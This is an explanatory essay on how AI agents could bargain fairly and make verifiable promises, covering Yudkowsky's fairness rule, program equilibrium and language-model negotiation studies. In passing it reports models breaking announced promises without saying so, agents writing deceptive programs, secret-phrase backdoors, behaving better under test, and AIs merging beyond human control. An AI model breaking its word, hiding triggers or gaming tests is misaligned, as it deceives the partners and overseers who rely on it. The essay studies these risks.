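Greedier proposers earn less on average, but people usually accept a slightly low offer. They are also much more willing to accept $2 if they know the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. They seem to be reacting to the proposer's choice as well as the amount.

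### A deal that each side thinks is unfair to itself

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule for such disagreements in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He imagines two agents that can read each other's code and play a prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

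| Outcome over four rounds | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 8 | 8 |
| Both always cooperate | 12 | 12 |
| The second agent defects once | 9 | 14 |
| What the second agent considers fair | 11 | 13 |
| A compromise | 10 | 11 |

The first agent considers 12–12 fair. If the second insists on defecting once, the first should refuse, even though it would get 9 by accepting and only 8 by refusing. Otherwise, any agent that could read its code would offer it only 9.

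Suppose the second agent sincerely believes that 11–13 is fair. (If the first agent gets 11, the second can get at most 12⅔, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) If the first agent accepted 11–13, it would give others a reason to adopt the same belief. But it can safely accept 10–11. The second agent then gets 11, less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing that 12–12 was fair, so it gains nothing from its different standard. The second agent can accept 10–11 for the same reason, since the first agent gets 10 rather than the 11 it would have got under the second agent's standard.

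The rule is that an agent accepts a division it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would have under the division the agent considers fair. Both agents think they got too little. They have wasted some of the possible gains, but each has more than the 8 it would have got without a deal.

To find such a compromise, each agent can prepare a list that starts with the outcome it considers fair. Each later entry is worse for both agents than the one before, and the agent that wrote the list loses more. Yudkowsky's example begins 100–100, 98–99, 96–98. The lists should meet unless one agent's idea of fairness is badly skewed. In that case, the agents make no deal.

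The cluster shows why overstating a claim doesn't pay. Suppose that A and B have no fallbacks and can use the units equally well, and that B considers 50–50 fair. For every unit B falls below 50, it insists that A fall at least a tenth of a unit below 50. A applies the same rule, starting from whatever split it calls fair. If A calls 60–40 fair, the most that each will let the other have is:

A's units = 50 − 0.1 × (50 − B's units)

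B's units = 40 − 0.1 × (60 − A's units)

Solving these, and repeating the sum for other claims, gives the following results.

| Split that A calls fair | Units for A | Units for B | Units idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60–40 | 48.9 | 38.9 | 12.2 |
| 70–30 | 47.8 | 27.8 | 24.4 |

A does best by claiming the share that B considers fair for it. A larger claim reduces A's share, and a smaller one can't get it more than 50. The rule therefore gives A no reason to overstate its claim, but if A does so anyway, out of stubbornness or by mistake, B loses a lot. When A raises its claim from 60 to 70, for example, B loses 11 units and A loses only about one.

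Yudkowsky adds that the penalty has to account for the other side's alternatives. If A can combine reduced shares from several partners, reducing each share may not penalize it.

### Accepting an unfair deal some of the time

Agents can get a similar result by randomizing whether they accept. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested accepting the 11–13 deal 80% of the time. The second agent would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get from the deal the first agent considers fair. Later versions of the rule use a slightly lower probability, so that the second agent expects less if it insists on its own deal.

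Suppose B thinks that 10 units each is fair, but A insists on 15 for itself and 4 for B. Neither gets anything without a deal. B should accept with a probability just under 10/15 (about 67%), so that A expects less than the 10 units it would get from an even split. The table uses 65%.

| B's response | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 15 | 4 |
| Accept 65% of the time | 9.75 | 2.6 |
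| Always refuse | 0 | 0 |

On average, A gets 0.25 units less than under the fair deal, and B gets 7.4 less. B also gets 1.4 units less than if it always accepted, but A no longer has a reason to make the demand. If B refused outright, it would lose 4 units and punish A far more than necessary.

When the systems have fallbacks, B must keep its probability of accepting A's demand below (*F* − *d*) / (*C* − *d*), where *F* is what A would get from the deal B considers fair, *C* is what A demands and *d* is A's fallback. In the commenter's example this limit is (12 − 8) / (13 − 8), or 80%. B should also go further below the limit as the demand grows, so that A's expected payoff falls the more it asks for.

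Once A has made its demand, B does better by accepting, because it gets 4 units instead of an expected 2.6. The rule helps B only if A foresaw B's response or if B's later partners will learn of it. A system that followed the rule in secret and dealt with each partner only once would get fewer units on average than one that accepted.

A cannot get round the rule by being unable to compromise. *Ultimatum Game* considers a robot whose code rejects any offer below $9, and advises offering it $9 at most 55% of the time, because otherwise people would have a reason to build such robots. But a farmer whose field yields less grain than seems fair should still harvest all of it, since nobody designed the field to extract a concession.

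### Garrabrant's fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) turned Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure. Each agent has a *fair set*, which contains every outcome in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes in which the agent exploits others. An outcome is non-exploited if it belongs to every agent's fair set. The procedure chooses an outcome that is Pareto-efficient among the non-exploited ones, though better outcomes may exist outside that group.

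This works only if the fair sets overlap. Garrabrant requires that, whatever the others do, each agent has some response that keeps the outcome in its fair set. Any mixture of two such responses must also qualify, and the responses must not change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, then guarantees that at least one outcome is in every fair set.

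Garrabrant's main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other 2. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If each objects only to the other getting more than it does, both cooperate. But suppose each thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. It then refuses to let the other have more than

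0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − its own payoff).

When both agents apply this limit, each gets 23/30, or about 0.77. That is more than three quarters of what each would get from full cooperation, even though each agent's standard of fairness entitles it to more than an equal share.

The procedure doesn't protect an agent that asks for too little. If one agent accepts as fair any outcome in which it cooperates, and the other objects only to getting less than its partner, then both fair sets include the outcome where the first always cooperates and the second always defects. Both sets also include full cooperation, and the procedure can't choose between the two.

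### How much has to go to waste?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky with a less wasteful solution, in which each side gets what the other side considers fair for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first agent gets 11 and the second gets 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. In the example that opened this section, A gets the 60 units B's rule allows it and B gets the 29 A's rule allows it, leaving 11 unused. Neither side's claim affects its own share, so neither gains by exaggerating.

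Another commenter showed that Yudkowsky's approach gets closer to Armstrong's as the penalties shrink, so the waste from the penalties can be brought close to zero. However small the penalties are, the disagreement itself still leaves 11 units idle until A or B changes its mind about what is fair.

If the systems shared the idle units afterwards, they would again have a reason to exaggerate what they consider fair. Suppose that B considers 50–50 fair and that they always split the leftovers equally. If A calls 60–40 fair, A gets 50 units, B gets 40, and half of the remaining 10 brings A up to 55. If A calls 70–30 fair, it ends up with 60. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong had already proved more generally that no bargaining solution can always be efficient without giving agents a reason to lie about their preferences.

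One commenter proposed giving the idle units to a third agent, C. The units wouldn't be wasted, and A would still gain nothing by exaggerating. This works only if C is outside the deal, can use the units, and can't secretly compensate A.

#### Why some penalty is still needed

Under Armstrong's solution, A gets 50 units whether it calls 60–40 or 70–30 fair, while B's share falls from 40 units to 30. A therefore has no incentive either to exaggerate or to be honest. One commenter pointed out that A would make the larger claim if it had even a slight preference for hurting B, or if it happened to break ties that way. A could also threaten to call 90–10 fair unless B changed its own standard, and it would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. Even a small penalty for exaggerating would leave A worse off than if it had been honest.

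The same commenter thought that penalties could shrink almost to nothing between highly intelligent agents that could read each other's decision procedures. Another argued that an agent known never to give in to blackmail needs no penalty. Both arguments depend on how well the agents can read each other. If B can't tell a sincere claim from a strategic one, keeping a penalty seems safer for B.

The right size for the penalty depends partly on how other responders behave. Suppose B accepts $3 out of $10 with a probability of 70%, so that the proposer expects $4.90, just less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. Suppose also that some more lenient responders accept $3 with a probability of 90%, which gives the proposer an expected $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is lenient and the proposer can't tell which ones are, offering everyone $3 pays better than offering $5. B would then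 have to refuse more often than the basic rule suggests to make the low offer unprofitable. *Ultimatum Game* offers this as a possible reason why people punish low offers so harshly.

### What happened when learning agents disagreed

Stastny and colleagues tested how much disagreement about fairness matters by training agents separately and then pairing them. In a prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the agents still cooperated. In games with several efficient outcomes they often failed to, even when they had been given no explicit standard of fairness. One training method settled on different outcomes in different runs, so agents from separate runs tried to cooperate in incompatible ways.

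In the more complex game, two agents collected coins on a grid. They could collect some coins alone and others only by moving onto them together. Collecting coins together produced the highest total but favoured one agent. Some agents learned to maximise the total, while others learned a standard that also penalised inequality and so let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take an extra coin. A score of 1 meant the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 meant that cooperation had failed completely.

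| First agent's standard | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement was disastrous in one direction (0.12) and harmless in the other (0.92), probably because in the harmless case each agent held the standard that favoured its partner, so neither objected to what the other did. If so, disagreement is dangerous when agents' principles happen to favour themselves, which is probably common when each owner chooses its own system's principles.

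The agents could also mistake disagreement for cheating. Each was able to punish a partner that stopped cooperating, and some punished partners that were only following a different impartial standard of fairness.

The agents in the "either" row and column could tell these cases apart. When a partner seemed to be following another acceptable standard, they picked a standard again at random instead of punishing the partner. If even one agent was this flexible, the score rose from 0.12 to at least 0.69. But flexible agents are easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts either standard will end up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one.

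Stastny and colleagues also proved a limit on what inflexible agents can achieve when each standard is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by departing from it alone. If B follows its own standard, A can't do better by sticking to A's standard than by going along with B's, because otherwise B's standard would not be an equilibrium. The same holds for B, so each agent can get at most what the other's standard gives it. Armstrong's solution gives the agents these shares, so it is the best that two such agents can do without changing their standards.

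These experiments used small networks that were trained for simple games and knew each other's payoffs exactly. They show how disagreement about fairness can ruin cooperation, but it is hard to know how often this would happen between current models, which can at least discuss what they consider fair.

### How language models handle unfair offers

Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent becomes gradually more likely to reject offers as they get less fair. By the formula above, an agent that considers 15–15 fair should accept a 16–14 split almost 94% of the time and a 20–10 split almost 75% of the time. The models in *Outraged AI* (2025), which could pay to punish unfair splits, punished 16–14 much more than 15–15 but only a little less than 20–10. An agent with such a sharp threshold would lose many deals over trivial differences. People, by contrast, punished more as the split got worse and less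 as punishment became more expensive. The models included GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, which are now old.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), GPT-4o tended to make concessions to get its proposals accepted, while people tended to trade within what they considered fair. The GPT-4o agents could gain as much in total as people did, but a partner that noticed this tendency could have exploited it.

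Models may also choose an equal split just because it's easy. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents shared resources for projects with different needs. They requested identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The agents had not asked each other what they needed, a problem they could have fixed by talking. Yudkowsky had in mind a different kind of inefficient but shared division, one that agents accept to protect themselves from exploitation.

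More complicated deals give negotiators more ways to miss possible gains. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 negotiation tasks and found that they agreed easily but rarely reached efficient deals. The Claude model came within 5% of the largest possible total gain in 21.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. Only 8.5% and 8.1% of cases, respectively, also ended in a reasonably even split, with neither side taking more than about 72% of the gain. These figures are not directly comparable with the 98.9% of the surplus that top models achieved in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, because that was an average, and many of the deals in the 160 tasks may have fallen just outside the 5% limit.

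In one experiment, AI agents missed deals that any reasonable standard of fairness would have allowed. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a Qwen model played three representatives, each seeking the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose which of four plans to offer, and all three voted. Two of the plans would have benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them half the time. The proposer did so in only 6 of 60 games, but in 31 of 60 when it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, and each representative vetoed any offer that would have reduced its own group's points. The deals were missed because of the proposer's choice of plan, which suggests that some apparent conflicts over fairness would disappear if agents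 considered more carefully what others would accept.

### When would capable agents find an efficient division?

Two capable agents should reach an efficient division if their positions are similar enough that every impartial rule gives the same division, or if both will accept the same standard. They could also do so with different standards if each could verify that the other sincerely held its own. A and B could then toss a coin between 71–29 and 60–40, which would use the whole resource and give them 65.5 and 34.5 units on average. But if A could choose its standard after learning about B, it would gain half a unit on average for every extra unit it claimed. This is a realistic worry, since the Rust agent on Anthropic's server proposed principled-sounding measures by which it expected to win. A would have to show that it had adopted its standard before it knew what it stood to gain.

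An inefficient but shared division makes sense when agents can't verify this, and when their response now will affect how others treat them later. Their standards of fairness also have to be reasonably close. If A and B each consider 90–10 in their own favour fair, and both apply the 10% penalty from the earlier example, they get only about 1.1 units each.

A more capable agent would see the idle units and want to renegotiate, but it would also see why its partner might refuse. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies changes that leave neither side worse off, however the bargaining would have gone. It gives an example in which many rounds of renegotiation achieve little because each agent expects the other to improve its offer every round, so it makes only tiny concessions and waits.

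One side may also not follow the procedure at all. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to converge on similar ways of bargaining. Rejecting unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if nearly everyone does it, or if the other side adjusts its demands to that policy. But B has made its policy independent of A's demands, to avoid exploitation, and A may do the same. Systems might also face high-stakes negotiations before they are capable enough to work any of this out.

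Even a system that understood the procedure might decline to use it. Suppose A is confident that B will back down, and A doesn't much mind a fight. If A agrees to the procedure, B no longer has to fear a complete breakdown, so B may demand more. A is then better off staying out. B could promise not to raise its demand, but A would have to verify what B would have demanded if A had refused, which is harder than checking most promises. DiGiovanni still expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more agents will accept them. DiGiovanni also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but objects to treating this as certain.

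The deepest gap in Yudkowsky's proposal is that it doesn't determine what is fair. He openly assumes a "magical" definition of fairness and asks what agents should do once they have one. The definition can't come from the payoffs alone, because there is no natural scale for comparing one agent's benefit with another's. *Ultimatum Game* likewise acknowledges that nobody has derived fairness from more basic principles of rational choice, and treats it as something like a focal point, an option that agents choose because they expect others to choose it.

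A focal point can be unjust. Suppose that most stronger systems sincerely consider 80–20 fair, and that B holds out for 50–50. With the same 10% penalty, A gets 46.7 units and B gets 16.7, which is less than the 20 B could get by accepting 80–20. If 50–50 were the common standard, A would gain by accepting it. Under this rule, agents gain by adopting whatever standard most of their partners hold, even one that favours the strong.

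## Can AI systems make promises that others can verify?

In the upgrade example, A attacked because nothing held B to its promise of an 80–20 split. Language models often break such promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six simple games. A public announcement stated what each player would do, and the model then chose its action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. That rate may make them look less trustworthy than they are, because the announcements were assigned by the researchers, not chosen by the models. Some of the changes also helped everyone, such as volunteering for a necessary task when nobody else had offered. But in games with only two options, the models took more than 70% of their chances to gain by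 going back on an announcement.

People back their promises with reputations, courts and the prospect of meeting again. These work less well for an agent whose owner can delete it and start another under a new name. But software allows checks that no person could undergo. One system could read another's code, run a copy of it to see what it does, or have the other system's chip certify which program it is running.

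### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what players could achieve by reading each other's code if this worked perfectly. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses that player's action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

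Take the prisoner's dilemma over the cluster, where A and B get 60 and 40 units if both keep to their shares, and 50 and 30 if both overrun. Overrunning gains a system 10 units and costs the other 20. Now suppose that each submits this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, keep to the agreed share. Otherwise, overrun.*

Both programs find a match, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. If B submits anything else, A's program overruns and B gets at most 30. If A submits anything else, A gets at most 50. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once and nobody punishes cheating afterwards. Two programs that always overrun are also in equilibrium.

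The programs cooperate only if they are identical, so an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make both overrun. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (2014), LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues named this program CliqueBot and pointed out that a population of such programs would split into incompatible cliques that defect against each other. Two earlier researchers had independently invented it, one in the programming language BASIC and the other as a mathematical formula, so their versions would have defected against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to anticipate every one of them.

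### Cooperation by proof

LaVictoire and colleagues designed FairBot to work out for itself which programs to cooperate with. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the rules of proof never prove anything false, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

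Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent with the code. To see why they cooperate, let *P* be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. If *P* had a proof, there would also be a proof that A's program cooperates and a proof that B's does.
2. A's program would find the proof about B's and cooperate. B's program would do the same.
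3. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The proof system can establish this just from the text of the two programs, before anyone knows whether *P* has a proof.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that whenever the system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.
5. So *P* has a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The argument for the fourth step is short. Logicians can construct a sentence *S* that means "if *S* has a proof, then *P* is true". Suppose that *S* had a proof. The system can check proofs mechanically, so it could also prove that *S* has one. Combining this with *S* gives a proof of *P*, and by the third step *P* is then true. So if *S* has a proof, *P* is true. This statement is *S* itself, so the system has proved *S*, and *P* follows.

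Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages and, in many cases, different systems of logic. They also don't need unlimited time, because they can limit their search to proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough.

The same reasoning can produce unpleasant surprises. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The proof is the same five steps with "cooperate" replaced by "defect". *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) presents a series of such reversals, which occur even though each side can see exactly how the other decides. A system can therefore read another's rule correctly and still not know what it will lead to.

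FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could gain 10 units by overrunning. LaVictoire and colleagues considered this wasteful and designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. So to get A to cooperate, B may need to show that it would have retaliated against defection.

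*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises a version of this theory with limited proof lengths in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and settles one matchup that earlier researchers had left open. Using proofs against arbitrary programs is much harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes verifying a general program that an opponent has written to be hard to analyse as hopeless in practice.

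### Cooperation by simulation

A could instead run B's program and copy whatever it does. But if B's program does the same, A's simulation of B must simulate A, which must simulate B, and so on forever.

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability, say 5%, each program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the result. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that this always ends because one of the nested simulations eventually hits the 5% case. That simulation cooperates, and every program above it in the chain does the same. At 5%, the chain contains 20 runs on average, and fewer than one in 100 chains is longer than 100 runs.

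The drawback is a small risk of exploitation. If B always overruns, A's program still keeps to its share 5% of the time, so B gets an average of 31 units (5% of 50 plus 95% of 30). That is less than the 40 it would get by cooperating.

According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), programs of this kind also cooperate with the proof-based FairBot, so A and B would not have to agree on a method in advance. Larger groups are more difficult. With three players, each simulation has to run two others unless it stops at random. If the chance of stopping is 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number keeps growing despite the random stops.

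### Language models as authors and readers

For a long time, programs were poor at analyzing each other's code. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament in which entrants could read their opponents' source code. Attempts at analysis failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with gibberish. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

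Suppose A keeps to its share only if it judges that B's program will do so too, and A is right with probability *r*. B then expects 40*r* + 20(1 − *r*) units if it submits an honest program and 30*r* + 50(1 − *r*) if it submits a cheating one, so honesty is B's better choice when *r* is above 75%. At 88%, B expects 37.6 units from honesty and 32.4 from cheating. This is encouraging, but the strategies in the test came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader. An opponent that searched for code A would misread might find some.

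Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs that played against each other. Each copy revised its program after seeing its opponent's previous code. Some agents were told to maximise their score honestly, some to deceive where it helped, and some just to maximise their score. The deceptive agents wrote programs meant to mislead their opponents, but did not do much better than them. In simulated evolution, where successful types spread, both honest and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over.

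Glass wrote strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. One player saw the other's strategy and could then share 60 units equally or take them all. Claude Opus 4.6 decided which choice the first player's strategy implied. Of nine strategies, the winner was "share if and only if the other would share with me". The strategy that always took everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last.

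When the winning strategy met itself, sharing and taking were both consistent with its text, as with two FairBots. The judge chose sharing, but the strategy didn't require this, and a more suspicious judge might have chosen taking. Two other models agreed with the judge in at least 96% of cases, but the disagreements still matter. Under Glass's scoring, a strategy loses about five times as much when another player refuses to share with it as it saves when it refuses to share. A cooperative system therefore has a good reason to make its intentions easy to read.

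Two of Glass's well-meaning strategies punished each other even though the judge read both correctly. One refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters, including players who shared with everybody. The other refused to share with anyone who would take from those generous players. The two strategies agreed about exploiters but disagreed about how to treat the generous players.

### Why a neural network is harder to read

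In all of these games, players could read the strategy that the others would actually use. Most current AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training. A could have all of B's numbers and still not know what B will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 essay, compares this with biologists' understanding of a worm. They have mapped its 302 neurons but still mostly don't understand how it works. B's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and the messages it receives, so A would need those too.

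Running a copy of B's model would be more informative. But B might recognise a test and behave better than usual, or its developer might have trained it to break its promises whenever it sees a secret phrase. If the phrase were 12 random letters, trying all of the roughly 95 quadrillion possibilities at a million per second would take about 3,000 years. A realistic test would also need B's private instructions, which might reveal that its fallback is only 10 units, so B could be more trustworthy and still end up with a worse deal.

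According to the essay, AI systems may not understand each other better than people do. Humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to judging each other, while separately trained systems may have little in common. More advanced systems might redesign themselves to be easier for others to understand, because this would get them better deals. Even then, a system could already have set up something in its surroundings to help it cheat later.

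B can often make a verifiable promise more easily through a separate, simple mechanism, such as the job-queue lock described earlier. A would then have to understand only the lock, not a neural network. A would learn nothing about B's intentions, and B might still run extra jobs from another account, but the promise would still be useful.

Partial knowledge of an opponent can also help programs cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma studied by Duclaux and colleagues, the more the programs knew about their opponents, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and the more emerged when successful programs spread.

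### What outside guarantees can verify

Several existing tools could support promises between AI systems, but each verifies something fairly narrow.

| Tool | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Which program and model a chip is running | What the model will do, and what runs on other chips |
| Escrow | That a deposit exists and a third party holds it | Whether anyone has broken the deal |
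| Smart contract | That a payment will follow when its recorded conditions are met | Whether the records are true |
| Third-party audit | What the auditor found, without revealing the owner's secrets | What the auditor missed, and what has changed since |

In trusted hardware, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that this shifts all the trust to the chip's manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs of a computation require less trust but are harder to use with large models. Hardware is most useful together with an audit, since it can show that the model now running is the one the auditor examined. But if the audit missed a secret phrase that changes the model's behavior, the chip will still certify the flawed model.

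An escrow agent holds a deposit and releases it only under agreed conditions. Since overrunning gains either system 10 units, deposits worth 15 units should be enough to stop it. B would get 50 by overrunning but lose 15, leaving it with 35 instead of 40. But escrow works only if someone can detect overrunning, and the cluster's operator can't see which system runs which jobs, so nobody would know whose deposit to take.

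A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreement automatically. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with pairs of language-model agents crossing a board of red and blue squares. Each agent had chips of only one colour and needed its partner's chips to cross squares of the other colour. Without contracts, agents broke an average of 32% of their promises to provide chips for each other's moves. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

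The researchers then let agents negotiate a contract before starting. In one version, the contract was written in code, and a program transferred the chips automatically. In another, the contract was in prose, and a judge model reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether the contract covered the move. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the coded contract and only 46% with the prose contract. Agents with prose contracts seemed to rely on them too much and often turned down further trades they needed.

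On boards where only one agent needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. This suggests the weaker party has the most to gain from enforceable promises. But many of the contracts gave both sides equal help, so the stronger agents may have failed to use their advantage. When agents could instead bargain over points, they often agreed to very unequal contracts. All the games paired copies of the same model, and most of the models were fairly old or small.

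Enforcement also depends on who runs it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* warns that a mediator may act in its own interest, which is one reason to use cryptographic systems that no single party controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends ways for agents to prove a fact without revealing the details, such as showing that they have enough money without disclosing their balance. It also recommends cancellation periods and named arbitrators, but these work only at human speed, and two agents could complete thousands of deals before a person looked at the first complaint.

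One unreliable agent can make cooperation more expensive for everyone, because its partners may start rechecking other agents too. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied agents that could pay to verify a partner's work. After one partner proved unreliable, some Claude models began rechecking their other partners.

### When only one side can check

Verification is especially difficult between unequal systems. If A is far more capable, it may be able to predict B accurately while B can't tell whether A is sincere. Only B can then make believable promises, but this doesn't help B in a prisoner's dilemma where both act at once. If B commits to keeping to its share, A overruns and B gets 20, instead of the 30 it would get by overrunning too.

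Changing the order in which the systems act can solve this. Suppose B promises to keep to its share if A does and to overrun otherwise, and A must act first, in B's view. A can verify B's promise, so it expects 60 units from keeping to its share and 50 from overrunning. A therefore keeps to its share, and so does B. In general, the party whose promises others can't verify should deliver first or pay in advance.

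In some deals, one side can't compensate the other in advance. In the earlier example where B had to let A into the cluster first, A could do so only if it already had something of enough value to B.

B could also ask a third system to check A. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that several systems could jointly build an arbitrator, more capable than any of them, only to judge whether promises are sincere. No single system could easily bias the arbitrator, because they would all watch its construction. Building it would take a lot of resources, and it isn't clear how much more capable it would need to be. As the weakest builder, B would also be the least able to notice if A had tampered with it.

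A less demanding option is a chain of trust. If systems A and C can each verify B but not each other, B could vouch for each to the other. But the chance of an error grows with each link. If each link is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of three links is right at every link only about 86% of the time.

### Would AI systems merge instead?

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) proposed a more radical solution. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge. Merged companies still have to get managers and employees to serve the company's interests rather than their own. Dai argued that AI systems could avoid this problem by jointly building a new AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then handing over everything they owned to it. They would need to verify the new AI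 only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than finding out what code an existing AI runs. Any society of AI systems might then merge voluntarily into one.

The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that advanced AI systems would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that systems that could merge would not need those laws. Dai also worried that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a competitive advantage, safer systems might lose out.

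The argument works best for systems whose goals are written down separately from the rest of the program. If the successor were another neural network, A and B still couldn't read its goals from its weights. A might also keep a hidden copy of itself or hold back some resources. Building the successor in a place that both sides monitor, and transferring resources gradually, would reduce these risks. But if A designed most of the successor, B might still miss a flaw that favoured A. Today's agents also have no authority to give away their owners' property.

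Another objection is that even if A and B could enforce an agreement, they would still have to agree on how to weigh their goals, as they would with a single system built to serve both companies. Supporters reply that enforcement is usually the larger problem. Big companies, for example, lose a great deal to shirking and infighting that everyone might agree to stop if someone could enforce the agreement. That may be true of people who already work for the same company, but A and B would be bargaining over everything they own.

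The weights determine the split in the earlier example, where B got half as much output from each unit as A and could use at most 40 units. Suppose the successor multiplies A's output by *w* and B's by 1 − *w*, and maximises the sum. If *w* is above one third, it gives all 100 units to A's goal. If *w* is below one third, it gives 40 units to B's goal and 60 to A's. No weight makes it prefer the 71–29 split under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The two systems could get that split on average by choosing the weight at random, with a 72.5% chance that it is below one third, but they would first have to agree on those odds.

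Readable programs also leave open which split the systems will choose. In the original cluster example, it is an equilibrium for both systems to submit "Sign for 60–40 if your program is identical to mine", but the same program with 85–15 or 45–55 is also an equilibrium. If A submits the 85–15 version and B submits the 45–55 version, the programs differ, so neither signs and the cluster stands idle, even though both programs keep their promises and each system can verify exactly what the other will do.

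## Does the power to commit prevent conflict or cause it?

A could try to avoid that outcome by locking its program first and leaving B to respond. Suppose A and B now have fallbacks of 10 units each and would settle on 50–50 if neither could bind itself. A locks its program so that it will sign for nothing less than 80 units, and proves this to B. B gets 20 units if it agrees and 10 if it refuses, so it agrees. The commitment gains A 30 units, and the systems use the whole cluster.

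But B can do the same. If each system locks in a demand for 80 before it sees the other's, the demands add up to 160 and both get only their fallbacks.

| Units for A, units for B | B waits | B commits to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A commits to 80** | 80, 20 | 10, 10 |

Game theorists call this kind of situation Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

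Committing can be a reasonable choice for A. If *q* is the probability that B commits, A expects 80(1 − *q*) + 10*q* units from committing and 50(1 − *q*) + 20*q* from waiting. Committing is better whenever *q* is below 75%. If each system puts the other's chance of committing at 50%, both commit and clash.

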